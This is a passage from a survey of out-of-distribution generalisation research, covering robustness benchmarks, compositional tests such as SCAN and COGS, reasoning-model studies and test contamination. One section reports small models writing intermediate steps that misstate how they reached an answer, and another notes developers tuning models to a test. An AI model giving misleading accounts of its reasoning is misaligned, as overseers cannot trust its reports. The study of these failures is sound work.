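Recht's line for ImageNetV2 can serve as $\beta$. Suppose model A scores 70 percent on the old photographs and 62 percent on the new ones, while model B scores 80 and 67. The line predicts 57.5 for A and 68.6 for B on the new photographs, so A's effective robustness is $+4.5$ points and B's is $-1.6$. B is still more accurate on both tests, but A's result is more interesting to a researcher because whatever produced it might also help a more accurate model.

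Effective robustness can rise just because ordinary accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues also report how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted test set. One such test uses video clips and scores each classifier on the worst of several nearly identical frames. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, but for ResNet-50 models, the training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

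Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness. A model's resistance to artificial damage, which ImageNet-C measures, was a poor predictor of its performance on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Most of the robustness methods didn't help with these natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, the best scored about 2 percentage points above what their ImageNet accuracy predicted, and one trained on 300 million images scored slightly below.

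### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern on other tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the ordinary one. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in shifted accuracy, after a standard rescaling of both. On satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4 percent. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the fitted line. Ben-David's bound would allow shifted accuracy to vary far more widely than this.

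Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model of how such lines could arise. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $t$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on it is

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

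The rescaled accuracy $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is a linear function of skill on every test set, so the rescaled accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. Suppose the new images are harder and lower every rescaled accuracy by 0.5. A classifier with 50 percent on the old test then falls to 31 percent, one with 84 percent falls to 69, and one with 98 percent falls to 94. Better classifiers lose less, as they did on ImageNetV2, even though only the difficulty of the images has changed.

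In this model, a single number, skill, determines a classifier's accuracy on every test set. That assumption fails when equally accurate classifiers rely on different features, as Miller and colleagues found with the tumour images. Classifiers that were 95 percent accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation, which is another example of underspecification. The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data was also much weaker for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise.

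Ordinary and shifted accuracy can even be negatively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that mislabelled training examples combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows how a shortcut can do the same, using training images in which vehicles tended to have a particular colour. Strengthening this tendency from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2 percent, but lowered the detection score for trucks by 21 percent on a test without the colour bias.

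Newer kinds of model have similar problems. Reward models score other systems' answers to guide their training. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models that judge answers about pictures, and found that they had learned shortcuts from the text alone, which worked on familiar data but failed elsewhere. A training method designed to counter the shortcuts raised average accuracy on six shifted tests from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. But in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that answer questions about images received extra training on cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. They got better at new cases of this kind but worse at ordinary ones, a trade-off that a single average over both would hide.

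Someone about to use a classifier in a new place needs to predict its accuracy there before anyone has labelled the new data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Some methods use the classifier's confidence, and one uses how often different classifiers agree. Most did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts. It is still safer to measure accuracy by labelling some of the new data, such as slides from a new hospital.

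### Special training methods

Researchers have proposed many methods for training classifiers to work in unfamiliar domains, such as new hospitals. Some penalise a network for representing data from two hospitals differently. Another, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group of training cases has the highest error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tools, and used it to compare nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, when carefully run, matched the best published results.

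Much of the apparent progress had come from the way researchers chose between versions of a model. Researchers train many versions with different settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and then pick one. If they pick the version that scores best in the new domain, they are using the test to choose the model. Picking by held-out data from the training domains avoids this, and *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains why it gives lower scores. Shortcuts still work on that data, so the version that scores best may be the one that relies on them most. Koh and colleagues compromised by choosing models by their scores in another unfamiliar domain, such as a set of wildlife cameras that appears in neither training nor the final test.

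Their results agree with DomainBed's. At the unseen hospital, three special methods scored between 59.5 and 68.4 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for ordinary training. Group DRO did help a toxic-comment filter that struggled because some kinds of comment were rare in its training data. It raised accuracy on the group the filter classified least accurately from 56.0 to 70.0 percent, still far below the filter's overall accuracy of 92.2 percent.

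Results are similar for systems that combine video, sound and other signals. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, and described the gains from those methods as marginal. On a test of judging sentiment in recorded speech, the best method got 66.6 percent and ordinary training 65.6. The gain was more than marginal on a test with faulty motors, where the best method got 78.2 percent and ordinary training 69.9. There was still plenty of room for improvement, since a network trained on the target motors' own data got 99.9 percent. However, one method that came first on a set of kitchen videos came last on the motors, so a user could not have known which to choose.

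Methods can do much better if they get some information about the new domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the learner a small amount of unlabelled data from that domain. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, its method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points. This problem is easier than DomainBed's, where the learner gets no data from the new domain, but it is realistic, since a hospital, for example, can usually supply unlabelled scans before it starts using a system.

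### Training on the web

All these tests of ImageNet classifiers depend on knowing what the classifiers trained on. That became difficult with models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. It classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet.

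CLIP looked unusually robust. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one version got 54.2 percent on ImageNet and 48.4 percent on ImageNetV2. Recht's line predicts about 40 percent for a classifier with that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 8 points. ObjectNet scores have risen too. HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification on ObjectNet* lists 35.8 percent for NASNet-A, one of the ImageNet classifiers that Barbu and colleagues tested, and 72.2 percent for ALIGN, which, like CLIP, was trained on web pictures and their text. A CLIP model trained on a much smaller set of 12 million pictures got only 15.2 percent, so learning from captions is evidently not enough by itself.

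Varied training may have taught these models to recognise a chair from any angle, or their training pictures may have included chairs from every angle. A sketch of a dog is out-of-distribution for a classifier that has only seen photographs, but a model trained on images from the web has probably seen many sketches. Son and colleagues cite several studies that point to such overlap, including one in which CLIP did worse on shifted tests after being retrained on cleaner data. That drop shows that the overlap helped CLIP, but not that it explains all of CLIP's advantage.

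Son and colleagues also examined the standard benchmarks for domain generalisation, in which a model might be trained on photographs and cartoons and tested on sketches. They found that the domains within each benchmark were close together by their measure of distance. Since CLIP also does well on these benchmarks without extra training, they concluded that its web training data probably already covered them.

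In a harder test, CLIP was trained further on ImageNet and then tested on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. CLIP tended to do worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of $-0.76$. The score combined how unfamiliar the pictures were with how unfamiliar the category names were. The unfamiliarity of the pictures alone predicted almost nothing about performance (a correlation of $-0.10$), but that of the names predicted much more ($-0.61$). New categories were apparently a bigger obstacle than a new visual style. However, the distances are measured from ImageNet, and data far from ImageNet may still be common on the web, where CLIP's original training data came from.

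Most researchers cannot afford to retrain CLIP without certain pictures, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget them. They trained it until its internal representations of pictures from the DomainNet collection were hard to tell from those of random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned pictures. Accuracy on clip art fell to 53.0 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for a copy trained only on the captioned pictures. But accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0 to 48.8 percent. The procedure therefore did some general damage, and the resulting model may differ from one that was never trained on clip art.

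### Word overlap and other tests of language

Language researchers have built shifted tests too, many of them for natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument". In ordinary test sets, a second sentence whose words all appear in the first usually follows from it, so a system can do well by checking for shared words. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test in which this shortcut and two related ones often fail. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", although every word of the second sentence is in the first.

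Researchers have often used a single such test as evidence that a model generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one shifted test predicts success on others. They further trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from either SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. They then tested the models on the other collection and on six further sets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, in percent, where guessing would give 50.

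| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI (many kinds of writing) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS (misleading shortcuts) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (questions people wrote to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
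| PAWS (misleading near-paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B appears to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but not at all if tested only on PAWS. The choice of test also affects which model looks better, since OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS.

Comparing final scores cannot settle the question, because a model that is better at the task in general will tend to do better on every test. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured accuracy repeatedly during training. Let $s_t$ be a model's score on the ordinary test at checkpoint $t$, and $s_t^{d}$ its score on shifted test $d$. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and took the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

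$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t).$$

This is much like effective robustness, but for one model at different stages of its training. The partial correlation of two shifted tests is the correlation between their differences. Suppose that at one checkpoint the curves predict 60 percent on HANS and 55 on PAWS, and the model gets 64 and 52. The differences are $+4$ and $-3$. If checkpoints that do better than predicted on HANS tend to do worse than predicted on PAWS, the partial correlation is negative.

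Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Some pairs of tests had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not show stronger correlations, and neither set of training examples gave clearer results than the other. The results in the table support their recommendation to test on several shifted sets before making any claim about generalisation.

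The correlations are weaker evidence. They describe how scores move together while one model trains, so models that do well on one shifted test may still tend to do well on others, as accuracy on the line would suggest. The study covers one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the older model family dates from 2022. Results also varied a good deal between the three training runs. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had already been trained on any of the test sentences, although they found no sign of outright memorisation.

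## Training experiments that withhold part of a task

Outsiders do not know exactly which pictures CLIP trained on, so its high scores are hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves and leaving out a chosen part of the task. They then know what is new in the test, as Marcus did when he trained networks only on even numbers. Many of these experiments test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

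### "Jump twice"

Anyone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". To test whether neural networks can do the same, *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. In the paper's best-known experiment, the training data include every kind of command for verbs such as "walk" and "run", but "jump" appears only on its own.

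| Command | Correct actions | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | yes |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | yes |
| run left and walk twice | LTURN RUN WALK WALK | yes |
| jump | JUMP | yes |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | no |
| jump left and walk twice | LTURN JUMP WALK WALK | no |

A system with the rule "for *x* twice, do *x* and then do *x* again" would get "jump twice" right. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were then standard in machine translation. When they split the commands at random, the best version got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. When they withheld the combinations with "jump", the best version got 1.2 percent right.

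The network scored 90.3 percent when the same experiment used "turn left" in place of "jump". The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen it next to other actions, but it had seen JUMP only alone.

Lake and Baroni accept that the training data may give too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to it. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it rose to 88.4 percent. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed far more examples than a person would. Even a network that did well with "turn left" made strange mistakes. It carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

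A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so researchers could also dispute what a pass shows.

### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether networks can translate a much wider range of sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes $\text{cat}(x_1)$ AND $\text{smile.agent}(x_2,x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the cat and $x_2$ is the smiling. The training data have deliberate gaps. In one, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject during training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but as an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

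The networks got 96 to 99 percent of ordinary test sentences right. On the 21 kinds of withheld case, a transformer averaged 35 percent and two recurrent networks averaged 32 and 16 percent. Nearly all the successes involved a familiar word in a familiar sentence structure. Every network failed on new structures. For example, after training on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", they failed on "The cake on the table burned", where the longer phrase is the subject.

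These scores depended heavily on details of the experiment. Eighteen of the 21 kinds of case involve only new uses of words, and the 2020 transformer cannot have got more than about 41 percent of those right. Three years later, Lake and Baroni trained another ordinary transformer that got 94 percent of them right. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the logical formulas also had a large effect on scores. COGS accepts only an exact match, so an answer with the right meaning but different variable numbers is marked wrong.

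With SCAN and COGS, researchers chose the gaps by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure how much the combinations in a training set differ from those in a test set. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a system must turn into database queries. A program built the questions from 443 rules. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and combinations of them compounds. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are the same in both sets, but the compounds differ.

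Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the sets is

$$D = 1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ for atoms and $\alpha=0.1$ for compounds. The low value for compounds means that what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose one compound makes up half the test set and another makes up the other half. If the first makes up only 1 percent of the training set, the divergence is 0.13. If it never occurs there, the divergence is 0.46.

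Keysers and colleagues then searched for splits whose training and test sets had almost identical atoms but very different compounds (a compound divergence of about 0.7). Three kinds of network scored 97 to 99 percent on random splits but only 15 to 19 percent on these. A common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22 percent. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. In COGS, by contrast, each tested combination is entirely absent from training.

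### Practice at combining words

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might discover general rules if it practised in many different environments with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a small transformer 100,000 training episodes, each with its own made-up language. In one episode, "dax" might mean RED and "lug" BLUE, while "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED. The words mean something else in the next episode, so the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to work them out from the episode's 14 examples.

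Lake and Baroni gave a new language of this kind to 25 people, who answered 80.7 percent of the questions correctly. The transformer averaged 82.4 percent when it sampled its answers according to their probability, and got everything right when it gave its most probable answers. It came from the most systematic of ten training runs. It also made some human-like mistakes, because its training included them. On SCAN's "jump" test, the method cut the error rate of an ordinary transformer from 99.27 to 0.22 percent. But transformers trained this way got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the new sentence structures in COGS.

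Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that nothing in a neural network guarantees this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) replies that the method is a kind of pretraining, because it merges many small languages into one large task. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the trained model still fails on several examples that require combining rules. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the method works only when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the practice episodes.

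Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found a failure that this condition doesn't explain. They retrained the transformer, which scored 95.2 percent on the original test. They then gave it examples of two rules, *f*, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and *g*, which keeps the order. The model reproduced all the examples, but it never gave the right answer to questions that chained the rules as *f*, *g*, *f*. It mostly answered as if all three rules were *f*. When asked about the two halves of a question separately, it got both right in 98.8 percent of cases. The questions were no longer than those in training, and the rules were of familiar kinds.

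In another experiment, Willkomm and colleagues paired a familiar left-hand side of a rule with a familiar right-hand side that had never gone with it in training, and the model got 95 percent right. When they moved the rule's name to an unfamiliar position or changed the number of arguments, accuracy fell to between 13 and 45 percent, although the number of examples was the same. They conclude that the model substitutes new symbols into structures from its training.

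This is strong evidence against the claim that the model applies rules systematically, but weaker evidence against the claim that it behaves like a person, because nobody has yet tested people on the chained questions. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports more favourable findings, that networks can learn to combine rules by practising on related tasks and that large language models trained on ordinary text show the same ability.

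The method also works outside language, as *Compositional-ARC* (2025) found with spatial puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues note that accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87 to 21 percent when training left out two-step ones. Practice at combining helps, but how much depends on which combinations the model has practised.

### Longer and harder cases

A simple way to withhold part of a task is to train on short cases and test on long ones. In one SCAN experiment, the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right. Some of its errors came from stopping too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2 percent. Willkomm and colleagues tested a transformer that had never produced more than eight symbols in training. Given the first eight symbols of a longer answer,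 it stopped there with a probability of at least 98 percent.

The amount of memory a task needs partly determines which kinds of network can handle longer inputs. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory that a program needs for them. A program can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s by remembering only "even" or "odd", but it has to store the whole string to reverse it. Recurrent networks learned the even-or-odd task and kept working on long strings, but failed to reverse them. Networks with an added stack, a memory that returns the last item stored first, could do both. Transformers failed at both, although they outperform recurrent networks at most language tasks.

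These results apply to networks that must produce the answer directly. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* that a current language model can also solve a long multiplication by writing and running a program. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its tools.

Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A long string of identical letters may be trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle can take many steps. Samiei and colleagues propose testing "Complexity OoD" generalisation, in which the test problems need more complex solutions than any training problem. They use a form of Kolmogorov complexity, $K(y\mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that turns a question $x$ into its answer $y$. A test case qualifies if

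$$K(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}}) > \max_{\text{train}} K(y_{\text{train}}\mid x_{\text{train}}).$$

This definition does not fit their own examples well. They regard $47\times 89$ as more complex than $3\times 4$ because it takes more steps. But one short program can multiply numbers of any size, so $K(y\mid x)$ never exceeds the length of that program. A difficult logic puzzle whose answer is "yes" also has low complexity under this definition, because a program can simply print "yes". Like the program lengths in Chollet's measure, $K$ cannot be computed in general, so Samiei and colleagues suggest practical substitutes, such as the number of arithmetic operations in a school maths problem. Counting steps captures their idea better than the formula does, although the count depends on how the problem is solved.

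### Visual puzzles with a withheld attribute

Raven's matrices, which are common in IQ tests, show a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver works out the rules that govern the rows and picks the missing picture from a set of answers, usually eight. For example, the shapes in a row might stay the same colour but get larger.

PGM, a 2018 collection of such puzzles, has eight versions that withhold different things. One withholds particular combinations of rule, object and attribute, such as a steady increase in the size of objects. Each version has 1.42 million puzzles, so many researchers preferred RAVEN, a 2019 collection of 70,000.

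RAVEN has a serious flaw that can let a solver find the right answer without looking at the puzzle. The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black square, the wrong answers might include a small black square, a large grey square and a large black circle. Most of the answers are large, most are black and most are squares, so a solver can pick the large black square by combining the most common attributes. In 2021 Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that a network given only the answer choices could score over 90 percent.

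I-RAVEN, the corrected version of RAVEN, generates its eight answer choices from the right answer. It copies that answer with one attribute changed, then copies both with a second attribute changed, then copies all four with a third changed. Each value of a changed attribute appears in four of the eight choices, so the most common value no longer identifies the right answer. Given only the answer choices, without the puzzle, the network did little better than guessing.

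In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk used the corrected puzzles to test whether a model can apply a known rule to a new attribute. In one version, the type of shape never changes within a row during training, while size and colour follow all the usual rules. In the test, the type of shape does change within a row, following one of those rules. They trained 13 models designed for such puzzles. The table gives the percentage accuracy of SCL, one of the best. Guessing would give 12.5%.

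| Attribute withheld | New puzzles like those in training | Puzzles with the withheld rules |
|---|---|---|
| None (I-RAVEN) | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Colour | 84.4 | 65.1 |
| Size | 94.0 | 65.6 |
| Type of shape | 95.9 | 49.5 |
| Colour and type | 96.4 | 32.0 |

The difference between the two columns somewhat exaggerates the failure, because puzzles in which an attribute never changes are easier. A fairer baseline is the 83.4 percent that SCL scored after training on every rule with every attribute. Its 49.5 percent when the type of shape was new is about 34 points lower, but still far above guessing, so the model had learned something that carried over.

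SCL, which has 0.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly outperformed a model with 24.7 million on average, so more parameters did not guarantee better results. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025) introduced a design that beat earlier methods in several settings, but found that tests that differed from the training data remained difficult even for the most recent models.

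### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues, studies what this training adds, using maths problems that programs generate from 40 templates. For each experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems, then tested it on three kinds of new problem.

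Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Dziri's (2025) summary, also titled *OMEGA*, reports average gains of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 points on harder ones. On logic-grid puzzles, the model started at 30 percent accuracy and reached 91 percent on familiar levels and 83 percent on harder ones. But the gains disappeared as difficulty rose. On the hardest of five levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3 percent whether the model had trained on the two easiest levels or on all four below it.

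Compositional problems combine two skills that the model has practised separately. For instance, a model might practise finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, then have to find the common divisor of two polynomials. Training often improved the separate skills a great deal, with accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rising from 13 to 69 percent, but accuracy on the compositional problems typically rose by less than 6 percentage points. In a further analysis, some closely related pairs of skills gained 7.5 to 15 points, but the gains shrank or disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills.

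Transformative problems look familiar but need a different method. During training, the model solves cubic equations by trying out fractions that could be roots. The test might include

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0,$$

which has no such root. The trick is to substitute $x=t-2/t$. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving $t^5-32/t^5=4$, which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$. Its solution gives $x=\sqrt[5]{8}-\sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196. After training, the model often scored 0 percent on problems of this kind. On one set, about the rank of matrices, training made it worse, and its accuracy fell from 70 to 40 percent.

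Sun and colleagues controlled the reinforcement learning but not what Qwen had learned before it. Qwen's original training data may have included the substitution trick, and some of the gains may come from skills it already had. Dziri cites an experiment in which Qwen models improved by more than 10 points even when the rewards were random or wrong. With only 1,000 problems, it is also unclear how far the result extends to longer training.

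In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues removed the uncertainty about earlier training by training very small language models from scratch. The models typically had four layers and were trained on puzzles about short strings of letters. One operation moves each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, and another moves every letter to the next position in the string. The model applies two operations in a row and writes down the string it gets after the first.

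The models got everything right on combinations of operations they had seen in training, but almost nothing right on a combination absent from training, even when both operations had appeared in other combinations. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and changing the question format lowered accuracy too. A small amount of extra training on the new cases usually fixed these problems.

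The written steps could also be misleading. The two operations give the same final string in either order. When a model that had practised only one order was asked for the other, it gave the right answer but wrote down the intermediate string from the order it had practised. Checking only the final answers would have missed this error.

### Do the failures persist at larger scale?

These experiments can identify why models' scores differ. If two copies of a model differ only in whether their training data included combinations with "jump", the missing combinations explain the difference in their scores. Rewording the questions for an already trained model cannot isolate a cause in this way.

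The main weakness is that most of the models are tiny by current standards. The COGS networks had about 10 million parameters, and Lake and Baroni's transformer had 1.4 million. Making such models somewhat larger has not helped much. Kim and Linzen found no improvement from a transformer five times the size, and when Willkomm and colleagues doubled the width of theirs, its accuracy on the original test rose by only 2.1 points.

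But large language models also learn from far more varied data, and variety may matter more than size. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* discusses the possibility that ordinary text gives a large model something like Lake and Baroni's practice episodes, since it constantly introduces new words and then uses them in combinations. Willkomm and colleagues suspect instead that the breadth of the data hides the same weakness. A current model may follow "dax twice" only because it has seen similar cases, as with copying odd binary numbers.

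OMEGA also tests larger models. Sun and colleagues gave increasingly complex problems to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. According to Dziri, DeepSeek-R1 had found the right answer and then abandoned it in about 38 percent of its wrong responses. The researchers had no control over the training data of these four models, which newer models have since replaced.

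A direct test would be to train two large models on the same data, except that one never sees a chosen kind of combination. This would be very expensive for a general-purpose language model, and removing every example from web text would be hard. The experiment is easier in fields with well-organised training data, and weather researchers have already retrained a forecasting model on data that left out the strongest storms.

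## Rewritten questions for language models

Developers publish few details of the leading language models' training data, so researchers can rarely be certain that a question is OOD. They also cannot withhold part of a task from training, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". Instead, they take a question that a model can probably answer and change something that should not matter to anyone who understands it. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on the original version. But the new question may also be harder or less clear, and most disputes in this area are about whether it is.

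### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen when websites copy a popular test's questions, bloggers write out solutions, or developers train models on practice questions that resemble the test. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this filter misses paraphrases and translations.

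Outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions and flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8 percent of the questions. A model could have seen these questions in training, but the search doesn't show whether it did.

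The second method was to reword 100 questions and check whether accuracy fell. It fell by about 14 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B but rose by 9 for GPT-4o, which had written the new versions. In a variant where the questions described things instead of naming them, the average drop is 7.0 points in one of the paper's tables and 11.5 in another. These results are too erratic to show much about any one model.

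The third method hides one of the wrong answers and asks the model to restore it. A model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the question before. Five of the six models did so on 13 to 21 percent of questions, and DeepSeek-R1 never did. Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure of 72.5 percent is much higher because it also counts cases where a model restored half the words of a hidden answer or one missing word in the question. A model that guesses well can often do that without having seen the test. Even the exact wording can be easy to guess, for example when the other three options are 10, 20 and 30.

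### New questions for an old test

Researchers can also write a new test and compare models' scores on it with their scores on the old one. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). In one GSM1k problem, Lee has six shares that cost $40 each, and the task is to find the price per share that would give a profit of $24 ($44).

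The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then used human annotators to check the match. Annotators trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, or 4.1 old ones in the same time. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

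Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each test, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points, so a small drop in one model may be due to chance, but a drop across a whole family is less likely to be. Every classifier had lost accuracy on the remade ImageNet test, which suggested that its photographs were harder. Many language models lost none on the new problems, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drops in the others.

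Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models with large drops had memorised GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what comes before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it trained on. For a problem made up of pieces $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and $c$ characters long, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also tailor a model to a test without training on it, for instance by keeping whichever version scores best.

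Even the models with large drops had learned something that generalised to new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them. The leading models may have done well because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

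### New names, numbers and clauses

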